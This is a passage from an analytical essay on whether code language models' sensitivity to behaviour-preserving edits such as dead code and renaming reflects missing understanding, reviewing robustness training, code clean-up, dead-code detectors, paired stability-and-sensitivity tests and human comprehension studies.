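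That reading is reasonable, but the model solved only 19 of the 110 tasks (17.27%). On SWE-bench Verified the same model lost about a quarter of its successes. A proportional loss here would be four or five tasks, which the variation between runs could hide. Familiarity is also a doubtful explanation for the drops that Mahmud and colleagues saw. If their agents had been relying on memorised code, the average drop should have been larger on SWE-bench Verified, which is older and better known, than on SWE-bench Pro, but it was about half as large (1.5 points against 2.8).

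## Whether training or code clean-up removes the sensitivity

If models fail on edited code because their training included too little of it, training them on more should fix the problem. Training a model to ignore one kind of meaningless change should also make it work better on other kinds. From about 2020, researchers tested both predictions on small networks. The first mostly held, but there is much less support for the second.

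### Training on edited copies, random or worst-case

The simplest method is *data augmentation*. The developer makes an edited copy of each labelled training program, gives it the same label and trains on both. Ramakrishnan and colleagues gave each copy one random edit from their eight kinds and minimised the combined error:

```
error for one program = L(w, x, y) + L(w, x′, y)
```

Here x is the original program, x′ the edited copy, y the correct answer and w the model's weights. The loss L grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct answer.

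*Adversarial training* replaces the random copy with the worst one the developer can find:

```
choose w to minimise:   average over (x, y) of   max   L(w, q(x), y)

q in Q
```

The inner step searches an allowed set Q for the edit q that causes the largest error with the current weights. The outer step then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The two steps alternate because changing the weights may change which edit is worst.

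The inner search is slow, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues prepared edited versions containing blanks in advance and filled in only the blanks during training. The table shows F1 scores for method naming on their small Java collection, before and after an attack that uses gradients to pick the single most damaging edit.

| Training | Sequence model: original / attacked | code2seq: original / attacked |
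|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.8 / 23.3 | 41.4 / 24.6 |
| With random edited copies | 38.8 / 27.8 | 42.3 / 23.4 |
| Worst edit, random blanks | 40.0 / 27.5 | 42.3 / 28.1 |
| Worst edit, blanks chosen by gradient | 40.7 / 32.0 | 43.6 / 31.6 |

Training on randomly edited copies of programs made the sequence model more robust but did not help code2seq, while adversarial training helped both. Training on single edits also made the sequence model more robust to five edits at once. On a second Java collection, five edits lowered the ordinary model's score from 32.3 to 9.8, but lowered the adversarially trained model's score only from 37.8 to 29.7.

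Some of the gain may have come from more training material. On one Python collection, adversarial training raised the sequence model's score by 16.0 points on attacked methods, but also by 7.3 points on unedited ones. More importantly, the attacks used the same eight kinds of edit as the training, so these results test only the first prediction.

Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, found a much smaller benefit from adversarial training. Their five networks predicted the types of expressions in JavaScript and TypeScript programs. They counted a prediction as robust only if a search of up to 1,300 rounds found no edit that made it wrong. The edits included unused expressions, renamed variables and changed constants. Adversarial training raised the share of robust predictions by between 0.2 and 7 percentage points. No network's share exceeded 58%, although all five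 were right on more than 80% of the unedited cases.

Bielik and Vechev attribute the sensitivity to the amount of code the networks take in. If a network uses hundreds of lines to predict one type, a change anywhere in them can affect the prediction, so they trained the networks to discard most of the input. Their method turns the program into a graph, uses gradients to estimate which parts influence a prediction, and keeps only the connections needed to carry information from those parts. Together with adversarial training and an option to abstain during the early stages, this raised one network's robust share from 52.1% to 67.0% and its accuracy by a point. Pruning should help with dead code in particular, because an unused expression can't affect a prediction if no connection leads from it, but the paper pools its results and doesn't report dead code separately.

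Letting a model abstain was also effective. One network that could decline to answer did so in about 70% of cases. The search couldn't make any of its correct answers wrong, though it turned 10% of them into abstentions. *Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code* (Bui and Yu, 2021) builds on the same idea, adding unlabelled code from outside the task to the training data so that the model learns to recognise unfamiliar input. This approach fits the explanation that models fail on edited code because it is unfamiliar, but a developer who has added one unused variable would still prefer an answer to an abstention.

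### Pulling equivalent programs together

*Contrastive training* needs no labels. The model turns each program into a list of numbers, its *representation*, and training pulls the representations of equivalent programs together while pushing those of different programs apart. Jain, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Code Representation Learning*, applied this method, which they call ContraCode, to 1.8 million JavaScript methods. They made up to 20 versions of each method with 11 kinds of edit, including both the insertion and the removal of dead code. The loss for one program is:

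```
loss = −log [ exp(s⁺) / ( exp(s⁺) + sum of exp(s⁻) over the other programs ) ]
```

The score s⁺ measures how similar the program's representation is to that of its equivalent version, and each s⁻ measures how similar it is to that of a different program. With 99 other programs that all score 0, an s⁺ of 4 gives a loss of about 1.03, and an s⁺ of 8 gives a loss of about 0.03. Without the other programs, the model could get a perfect result by giving every program the same representation. Jain and colleagues used more than 100,000 other programs at a time.

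They then tested whether the representations could distinguish pairs of programs that solve the same contest problem from pairs that don't. The score is the chance that a matching pair looks more similar than a non-matching one, so random guessing scores 50%. An attacker edited one program in each pair and kept the most damaging of 4 or 16 versions.

| Training | Unedited | Worst of 4 | Worst of 16 |
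|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in hidden tokens | 74.0% | 25.8% | 4.5% |
| Contrastive | 75.7% | 65.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 79.4% | 37.8% | 10.1% |

Contrastive training helped a lot under attack, although a score of 58.3% isn't far above guessing. The model trained both ways did best on ordinary code but much worse than the purely contrastive model on edited code, so developers who choose a model by its accuracy on ordinary code could easily pick the fragile one. However, the attack again used kinds of edits that were also used in training.

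Adding edited copies to ordinary labelled training lowered accuracy on unedited code in all three comparisons, for instance from 45.7% to 44.1% in type prediction. One of the edits deletes lines at random, which can change the code's behaviour, so the edits that preserve behaviour may not have caused the drop.

Training a model to represent equivalent programs similarly may also teach it to ignore every small change, including one that introduces a bug. *Towards Learning (Dis)-Similarity of Source Code from Program Contrasts* (2021) addresses this by generating a "hard negative" for each program, a close variant that the model must learn to represent differently.

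### Training on one edit and testing on another

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested the second prediction directly. They used six small transformers, including CodeBERT, and two collections of C and C++ code, Devign and the larger VulDeePecker, which has mainly memory and resource errors. Their ten basic edits include inserting code that never runs, adding and removing comments, inserting white space, renaming, and reordering a function's parameters. For an eleventh, they applied one of the ten at random to each function.

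For each edit, they first trained a model on the original functions and tested it on edited ones. They then trained a second model on functions with that edit and tested it on functions with the same edit and on functions with each of the other edits. The table shows the average change in score relative to a model trained and tested on the original functions.

| Training functions | Test functions | Devign, accuracy (originally 65.7%) | VulDeePecker, F1 (originally 87.2) |
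|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Edited | −2.5 points | −4.3 points |
| Edited | Same edit | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Edited | Different edit | −3.2 | −5.9 |

Risse and Böhme calculate that training on the same edit used in testing recovered about two-thirds of the lost performance. Training on a different edit recovered none of it and, on average, made the loss worse. They conclude that the models overfit to the particular edits in their training data, which is consistent with the view that the models rely on surface patterns.

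They report that training on a different edit increased the loss by 30.2% on Devign and 77.5% on VulDeePecker. The second figure exaggerates the effect because it averages percentage changes across six models, and one model's loss rose from only 0.6 points to 2.0, which is a large percentage increase. Two of the six models did slightly better on VulDeePecker after training on a different edit.

The design may also have made the transfer look worse than it is. Augmentation, as they define it, applies the edit to *every* training function, so the model is never trained on an unedited one. If every training function contains a block that can't run, a function without such a block is unfamiliar. Keeping the originals alongside the edited copies, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues did, would be a fairer test of transfer.

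The same paper contains some evidence of transfer. When Risse and Böhme trained models on a random mixture of nine edits and tested them on the tenth, the models recovered part of the lost performance. They recovered more than models trained on a single different edit, but less than models trained on the test edit itself. This fits the unfamiliar-code reading, on which more varied training should help. But three of the ten edits involve comments, so a model tested on one of them had usually been trained on similar edits.

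The results for individual edits fit that reading less well. Risse and Böhme measured how likely the edited code was under a simple statistical model, and only renaming the parameters made it less likely than the original. Yet renaming was one of the least harmful edits, lowering the detectors' accuracy by about 1 point or less. Adding a small function and a call to it lowered accuracy by between 1.8 and 18.1 points, depending on the detector. The statistical model looks only at pairs of neighbouring tokens, though, so it is a crude measure of what is unfamiliar to a transformer.

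### Vulnerable functions and their patches

A detector should also change its answer when a programmer fixes the flaw. To test this, Risse and Böhme collected 13,100 vulnerable functions from Devign and the repaired version of each. Detectors with ordinary training averaged 65.7% on the usual test but 43.4% on these pairs.

That is a strange result, because a detector that gives both functions in a pair the same label would score exactly 50%. A score below 50% means that a detector reversed both labels in more pairs than it got fully right. CodeBERT scored 29.4%, so it must have labelled the vulnerable version safe and the repaired one vulnerable in at least 41% of pairs. The patches evidently did change these models' predictions, but in the wrong direction.

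Training on the pairs raised the average on pairs to 59.8%, but these models scored only 55.9% on the usual test. Wrong labels partly explain the low scores. When Risse and Böhme checked 100 of the supposedly vulnerable functions by hand, they confirmed a vulnerability in 68, found none in 23 and couldn't decide on the other 9. Such errors limit how well any detector can do, but they don't explain a score far below 50%.

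### Newer language models

The models in these experiments are now outdated. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, repeated the patch test with five language models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are still far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. They trained each model on vulnerable functions mixed with either unrelated safe functions or their patched versions.

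After training with unrelated functions, Qwen3-8B reached 81.3% accuracy on a test of the same kind. On vulnerable functions and their patches, it reached only 58.1% and labelled 94.4% of the patched functions vulnerable. Training on patches instead gave 57.5% on the patch test. About 56% of the functions in that dataset are vulnerable, so always answering "vulnerable" would score almost as well. Noisy labels also lower these scores, but using a larger model and training it directly on the task did not solve the problem.

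Huang and colleagues also trained versions that write out their reasoning before answering. These raised fewer false alarms on patched functions but missed more real vulnerabilities. Seven edits, including `if (0)` blocks and unused functions, hurt performance less in the models trained with reasoning than in those trained without it. None of the models were trained on edited code, so this study doesn't repeat the comparison between edits seen in training and different ones.

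*ConceptCoder* (2026) comes closer to testing transfer. It adds a stage of "concept learning" to ordinary training for vulnerability detection, then edits only the test functions. The edits are unusually difficult because they insert dead calls and variable names that appeared only with the opposite label during training. Concept learning made every model more robust than ordinary training did, and small models gained the most. This suggests that better training can help even when it doesn't include the test edits. But the paper describes F1 scores above 30 as high robustness, so the models were still far from reliable.

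*EditLord* (2025), which trains language models to rewrite code by explicit rules, reports one of the few results on removing the sensitivity. The edits it tests include deleting unused variables, unused headers, comments and white space. Single edits rarely changed the output much, so the researchers had to combine them all with thorough renaming to get a substantial effect. Under this combination, rule-based training reduced the drop in one readability measure by up to 58.1% compared with the best earlier method.

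Robustness training can also reduce ordinary performance. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) trained 198 versions of six models, nearly all on prompts with typing errors, swapped words or rephrased sentences. The models became more robust to such prompts but usually solved about 1% to 3% fewer problems than models trained on clean prompts. These edits were to English instructions, so the size of the trade-off may differ for dead code.

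*SemRep* suggests that a model trained to produce equivalent programs might learn to restore edited code to a standard form before working on it. Ordinary software can already do some of this restoration.

### Cleaning the code first

A developer can undo trivial edits before the model sees the code instead of teaching the model to ignore them. A compiler pass can delete unreachable branches and dead stores, and a formatting tool can join each declaration to its first assignment. These steps reduce all five versions of the array method to the same text, the short version with no unused variable.

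If C is the clean-up step, the guarantee takes one line:

```
C(T(p)) = C(p)   implies   M(C(T(p))) = M(C(p))
```

If clean-up reduces the original and edited code to the same text, a deterministic model must give the same answer for both. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the probability of each answer is still the same for both versions. Training on edited code cannot guarantee this.

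For the same reason, consistent answers after clean-up don't show what the model has learned. Clean-up removes the edit before the code reaches the model, so the guarantee would hold even for a program that picked its answer by counting the letters in the file. Given the raw code, the model may change its answer just as before. Risse and Böhme acknowledge that extra processing could neutralise some of their edits, but they used those edits to find out what the models had learned, and clean-up would have hidden it. Clean-up is still enough for a company that only wants consistent answers.

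The guarantee fails when the tool can't recognise the dead code. Suppose a program calls a function `f` and the next line is `total = -1;`. That line is unreachable exactly when `f` never returns. A tool that could always determine whether `f` returns could also decide whether any program eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. A tool that must not change the program's behaviour therefore keeps any code it can't prove dead, so some inserted dead code will always remain.

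Attackers can get dead code past clean-up tools with simple tricks that don't rely on Turing's theorem. *DCE-LLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) collects 62 patterns of unreachable code, most of which both compilers and programming editors missed. One sets `b = math.floor(a)` and then tests `if a < b`, which can't be true because rounding down never makes a number larger. Another puts `if a < 0` after `assert a > 0`, but that branch can run when assertions are off, as they are by default in Java and can be in Python. A tool that deleted the branch would sometimes change what the program does.

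Clean-up can also delete useful code. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a programmer builds a string called `s3` but later writes the quoted text `'s3'` where the variable should be. The variable is unused because of this mistake, so deleting it before asking a model to look for bugs removes the best clue. In code completion, clean-up would delete a variable that the programmer has just declared and is about to use. If the model's answer is a line number or a patch, someone also has to translate it back to the original file.

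A more aggressive approach keeps only the code relevant to the question. *LLMxCPG* (2025) uses one language model to write a query that searches a graph of the program and extracts the paths that might contain a vulnerability. A second model judges the extract, which is 68% to 91% shorter than the original. Removing comments from the program changes nothing, because the extracts never contain any. Inserting code that never runs lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 66.5% on one collection. That collection has only 40 vulnerable test functions, and the second model detected five fewer of them. The researchers also inserted the dead code into the extracts, after the step that might have removed it, so the experiment shows that the second model is still sensitive to dead code but doesn't test how well the extraction protects that model.

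### Models that look for dead code

DCE-LLM is a trained system for finding dead code. A CodeBERT classifier labels a program as containing unused code, unreachable code or neither. To locate the dead code, the system deletes one line at a time and checks whether the classifier's confidence that the program contains dead code falls. For a condition such as `if a < b`, it hides the condition instead, since deleting it would change how the rest of the program runs. A language model with 7 billion parameters then examines the suspicious lines, explains the problem and proposes a fix.

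Chen and colleagues report F1 scores above 94 for both unused and unreachable code. They trained on 32 of their 62 patterns and tested on the other 30, so what the system learned seems to carry over to new forms of dead code. But they filled the unreachable branches with randomly generated code and used the unmodified originals for comparison. The system may therefore have learned to spot a block that doesn't belong, without determining whether its condition can be true. Testing it on the same blocks under conditions that can be true would settle this. A clean-up tool with this error rate also can't guarantee that it will treat two versions of a program the same way or keep every line the program needs.

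Their survey of existing code may be more important for the explanation that models fail because the inserted code is unfamiliar. They found dead code in 45.3% of the Java programs in CodeNet, a large public collection of contest submissions. The share is probably lower in professional projects, since nobody reviews contest submissions, and most of this dead code is likely to be leftover variables and imports, not `if (false)` blocks. Still, a model trained on public code must have seen many unused variables. If adding `int spare = 42;` changes its answer, the reason can hardly be that unused variables are new to it, although a particular name or position might be.

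Removing dead code can also change predictions, at least for older models. Jain and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Wang and Christodorescu in which a compiler pass that removed dead code changed up to 12.7% of the predictions of models that classify algorithms. Unfamiliarity is an unlikely explanation, because this edit makes programs tidier. A developer who adds a clean-up step to an existing tool should therefore expect a one-time change in some of its answers, and should measure its accuracy again on the cleaned code.

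## Whether stable predictions show understanding

Clean-up and further training can both make a model's answers more stable, but stability alone is easy to achieve. A defect detector that outputs "no defect" for every program passes every test built on trivial edits, because its answer never changes.

If a model's answer changes after a trivial edit that preserves the program's behaviour, this proves that its answers don't depend on behaviour alone. An unchanged answer proves much less. Even if a model gives the same answer to any two programs that behave alike, this shows only that its answer M(q) for a program q is some function g(B(q)) of the program's behaviour B(q). That function could return "no defect" for every behaviour.

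Testers can't try every edit, and a model can give stable predictions under the ones they try without understanding the code. For example, a detector that reports a defect in any function with more than one loop would give the same answer after a tester added a dead store, deleted an unused variable or split a declaration, even though it ignores what the loops do.

### Edits that should change the answer

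To catch such models, a tester also needs edits that change what the program does. In the array method, replacing `total += x` with `total -= x` changes the result for 4, 5, 6 from 15 to −15. A model's ability to change its answer after an edit like this is its *sensitivity*. Together, the two kinds of edit give four possible outcomes:

| | The answer stays the same | The answer changes |
|---|---|---|
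| The edit preserves behaviour | Right, if the original answer was right | Something other than behaviour influenced the answer |
| The edit changes behaviour | The model missed the change | The model reacted, but its new answer may also be wrong |

Tests with trivial edits cover only the top row. For the bottom row, the tester must make sure that the edit changes the correct answer to the question asked. If the question is about an empty array, for example, both versions of the method return 0, so a model that gives the same answer for both is right.

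In this invented example, a tester evaluates two defect detectors using 100 functions and two edited versions of each, one with a dead store and one with a real bug. The last two rows show what a constant answer and a coin toss would score.

| | Answers changed by the dead store | Answers changed by the bug | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 4% | 88% | 84 points |
| Detector B | 4% | 6% | 2 points |
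| Always "no defect" | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

Two models can be equally stable under trivial edits even if only one is useful for finding bugs, so a test that uses only trivial edits can't distinguish them. A better test also makes edits that change what the code does, and compares how often a model's answers change after each kind of edit. If the answers change for reasons unrelated to behaviour, the two rates should be about the same. Both kinds of edit should alter a similar amount of text, or a difference between the rates may partly reflect the size of the edits.

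Even a large gap doesn't show that the new answers are right. Risse and Böhme tested detectors on vulnerable functions and their patched versions, and some of the detectors changed their answers in the wrong direction.

### Stability and sensitivity in the models of 2024

*An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2024) measured both rows for four models: Code Llama, DeepSeek-Coder, MagicCoder and GPT-3.5. Each model first wrote Java and Python solutions to 164 short programming problems, so that the code would be familiar to it. The researchers then edited these solutions and asked the model to summarise them, name them and predict their output.

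Four of the edits preserved behaviour: converting loops, flipping if-else branches, renaming variables and reordering parameters. The other four changed it by negating a condition, removing a condition, replacing an arithmetic operator or deleting the line that defines a variable. None of the eight edits inserted dead code. The table shows how often the answers changed, averaged over the four models.

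| Task | Language | After preserving edits | After changing edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output prediction | Java | 33% | 45% |
| Output prediction | Python | 40% | 49% |
| Method naming | Java | 38% | 54% |
| Method naming | Python | 52% | 59% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models were better at staying stable than at detecting real changes. But a model that never changed its answer would fit that description perfectly, so the difference between how often answers changed after real changes and after harmless edits is more informative. That difference was only 7 to 16 percentage points, so most of the answers that changed after a real change would probably have changed after a harmless edit too.

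For summaries there was no gap: the new summary scored about 0.9 for similarity to the old one, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the edit had changed the code's behaviour. In one case, the researchers negated two conditions in a function that checks for prime numbers, so that it returned false for every number from 2 upwards, but Code Llama's summary stayed much the same.

These figures probably understate the models' sensitivity. An edit can change a program's behaviour without changing its output on the input tested. Deleting `int data = 10;` above `return data + 1;`, the paper's example of one edit, leaves a Java program that doesn't compile and so has no output to predict. A broken sorting function is still meant to sort, so a model can reasonably predict the same name for it. And a similarity score can rate "returns true if the balance is negative" and "returns false if the balance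 is negative" as nearly the same. The prime-number summary is still a plain failure, but some of the small gaps must come from the tests rather than the models.

### When an unchanged completion is wrong

Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, used an edit that preserves the behaviour of a whole program but changes what a model should write next. They negated the condition of an if-else statement, swapped its branches, and then cut the program off just after the condition. In this simplified version, the model has to continue from the last line:

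```python
# original: the next line should be "return a"
def larger(a, b):
    if a > b:

# edited: the next line should be "return b"
def larger(a, b):
    if a <= b:
```

In one example, the code model StarCoder completed an if-else statement whose condition had been negated. It should have swapped the two branches, but it wrote them as it had for the original condition, so the program was wrong. A test that rewarded unchanged answers would have counted this as a success.

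They tested ten models, including several sizes of Llama 2 and Code Llama, and measured how often an edit changed whether the finished program passed its tests. Swapping two independent statements, which should not affect the continuation, changed the outcome in 5% to 13% of cases, depending on the model and problem set. Negating the condition changed it in 16% to 33% of cases and had the larger effect for every model on both problem sets. For the largest Code Llama model on contest problems, swapping statements changed the outcome in 7% of cases and negating the condition in 32%, so a study that only swapped statements would have made the model look robust.

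Part of the gap between the two edits probably comes from unfamiliar conditions rather than missed logic. When Hooda and colleagues replaced `>` with `<=`, StarCoder's success rate fell by 16.9 points, but the reverse replacement lowered it by only 1.5 points. Both replacements test whether the model detects the same reversal, but `>` appears 3.8 times as often as `<=` in its training data.

The models that Hooda and colleagues tested often missed a reversed condition, which a stability test alone would not have revealed. But their conclusion that the models "lack understanding" of how data and control flow through a program is too strong, because even the most damaging edit left about two-thirds of the outcomes unchanged.

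### Dead code next to a real change

*SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of both rows with dead code. It applied one to five edits to each of 418 short Python programs. Five types of edit preserve behaviour, and two of those insert dead code, either an unused assignment or an `if` block that never runs. Four types change behaviour, for instance by swapping `+` with `-` or `and` with `or`, and each program received at most one edit of these types.

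Five models from 2024 and 2025 then received the original and edited programs side by side and had to decide whether the two were equivalent and, if not, which edit had changed the behaviour. The table gives their accuracy on all pairs and on the pairs with five edits.

| Model | Equivalent or not: all pairs | Equivalent or not: five edits | Which edit: all pairs | Which edit: five edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
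| Qwen3-235B | 99.7% | 99.9% | 93.5% | 92.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.2% | 97.1% | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 94.7% | 91.9% | 54.4% | 34.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.9% | 60.7% | 22.7% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 55.5% | 53.7% | 61.1% | 44.2% |

Saghatchian and colleagues don't report accuracy for dead code separately, but every pair with five edits includes at least one dead-code insertion. No edit appears twice in a program, so an equivalent pair with five edits must contain all five preserving types, and a non-equivalent pair must contain four of them. Qwen3 misjudged one of these 900 pairs. In the half that were not equivalent, it also usually found the edit responsible, despite the surrounding dead code and other harmless edits.

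Llama-3.1, by contrast, systematically picked harmless edits as the cause. It was right only 3.3% of the time, while a random pick among the five edits would be right 20% of the time. Saghatchian and colleagues report that it often picked renaming or the block that never runs.

GPT-4.1-nano almost always answered "not equivalent", so it recognised 99.3% of the non-equivalent pairs but only 11.6% of the equivalent ones. Yet when told that one of the edits had changed the behaviour, it identified that edit more often than Mistral did, an ability that its bias towards one answer had hidden.

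The strong results have limits too. The edits that change behaviour only swap operators or flip a `True` or `False`, and the prompt for the second task describes all nine types of edit. A program that only compared the two texts could do well without working out what either version does. Judging two versions side by side is also easier than answering separate questions about each, because the input shows exactly what changed.

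In another task, the models had to list all the edits in order, and the best model did so for only 39% of pairs. Saghatchian and colleagues treat this as a limit that even the strongest models haven't overcome. But part of the difficulty is artificial. The block that never runs contains a variable named using a hash, a number computed from the whole program when the block is inserted. Whether the block is inserted before or after certain other edits can therefore affect only an arbitrary name, such as `token_depth` or `cursor_scale`. The benchmark counts only one of those orders as correct, even though a reader can't tell which one was used.

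### Dead code and human programmers

People don't always read equivalent code the same way either, and we still say they understand programs. In a study of 73 participants, Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (*Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, 2017) found that tiny patterns in code make people misread it more often than equivalent code without them.

Romano, Vendome and colleagues studied dead code in particular. In *Are Unreachable Methods Harmful?* (2016), they gave 47 students a small Java program that manages coffee and tea sales. One group received the original, with 116 methods, and the other received a version without its 44 unreachable methods. In *A Multi-Study Investigation Into Dead Code* (2018), they added two smaller experiments with a music player of about 42,000 lines. The students had unlimited time to answer five questions about the code.

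| Program | Students | Fully correct answers without dead code | Fully correct answers with dead code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee sales | 47 | 68% | 55% |
| Music player (Italian students) | 19 | 51% | 20% |
| Music player (US students) | 11 | 48% | 13% |

Across all 77 students, 61% of answers were fully correct without dead code and 41% with it. Dead code didn't slow the students down significantly, so its main effect was to mislead them.

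In the sales program, two classes each contain a method called `removeSmallBags`, but only one ever runs, and that one updates the database. A student who finds the other will wrongly conclude that a sale leaves the database unchanged. The decoys in Mahmud and colleagues' experiment misled a coding agent in a similar way.

The effect disappeared once the students knew the program. When the same 47 students then modified it, they completed 54% of the changes correctly if it had no dead code and 53% if it did.

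These experiments don't show that an unused variable would confuse anyone. Romano and colleagues studied whole dead methods and classes, and they designed the questions around the dead code, which probably made the effect larger. Most participants were students. Chin and Holmes (2026), in *Put The "Code" Back In "Code Comprehension Study"*, warn that studies of how people read code often contradict one another, even when they use similar research methods.

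The comparison with people therefore excuses only some of a model's mistakes. A competent programmer might also follow a plausible but dead method, but hardly any programmer would add an unused 42 to the total of an array.

Correct answers can also mislead, whether they come from people or models. Feitelson, a computer scientist who writes about experiments on code comprehension, warns that participants may find shortcuts and complete a task without understanding the code.

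### Having an ability and using it reliably

A person who can understand a program may still misread it when tired. A model may likewise have an ability but not use it reliably, so ability and reliability need different tests. A tester should check for the ability under good conditions, such as room to reason step by step, and measure reliability under the conditions in which people will use the model.

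Asking a model to reason before it answers can make a large difference. When Saghatchian and colleagues asked Qwen3 for an immediate answer, in 43.5% of cases it correctly identified the edit that had changed the code's behaviour. When they asked it to reason first, it was right in 93.5%. Among pairs with five edits, the figure rose from 18.2% to 91.3%. The model was the same each time, so the low scores can't show that it lacked the ability, but a user who asks for a quick answer won't get the benefit of it.

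Orvalho and Kwiatkowska found something similar with edited programs, though the evidence is weaker. SemCoder correctly predicted the output of 48.0% of the original contest programs. For another 36.5%, it failed on the original but succeeded on at least one equivalent version. It may have been able to predict the output of many of these programs but failed because of how the originals were written. But each program had up to ten edited versions, so some of the extra successes were probably due to luck.

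A tester can also tell a model that its answer was wrong and let it try again. On the short function from their study that starts with a one-element set, Qwen2.5-Coder first gave the wrong output but corrected both its answer and its explanation when told it was wrong. With the set renamed to a random string, its answer was still wrong after five rounds. The second failure looks more serious because a slip should be easy to correct. For dead code, a tester could also ask whether the inserted line ever runs and whether anything reads its value. A model that answers both questions correctly but still adds `spare` to the total is not using those answers when it predicts the output.

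### What each reading can claim

A changed answer alone doesn't show that a model can't work out what a program does. A proponent of the surface-pattern view who claims this inability needs to point to a model that fails on both rows of the table even in good conditions. The summaries from 2024 come closest, but those models weren't given especially good conditions. An unchanged answer doesn't refute the surface-pattern view either, because the model may rely on a pattern that the edit left alone. Thimmaiah and colleagues avoided this problem by changing what the operators mean, so that a model relying on the usual pattern gives the wrong answer.

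If a model understands code, its predictions should stay the same after common edits, but they should also stay the same if it fails mainly on unfamiliar code. To support the second explanation, a researcher would have to show that the model detects changes in what ordinary code does and misses them mainly when the code looks strange. StarCoder's trouble with the rarer operators fits that pattern, but nobody has compared common and rare forms of dead code in the same way.

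Edits that change behaviour are often the better test for memorisation. Suppose a model has memorised that the array-summing method returns 15 for 4, 5, 6. Adding a dead store leaves 15 correct, so the model can pass by recalling it. If the tester changes `int total = 0;` to `int total = 1;`, the correct answer becomes 16, and a model that still answers 15 may be repeating what it memorised. It may also have misread the line, so the tester should try the same change on a new program that the model can't have seen.

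People who care only about reliability don't have to settle what understanding is, but they need both change rates. How much each rate matters depends on the job. Some false alarms are acceptable in a tool that screens code for security flaws if it rarely misses a real one, but programmers will soon ignore a tool that comments on every change they make if harmless edits keep setting it off.
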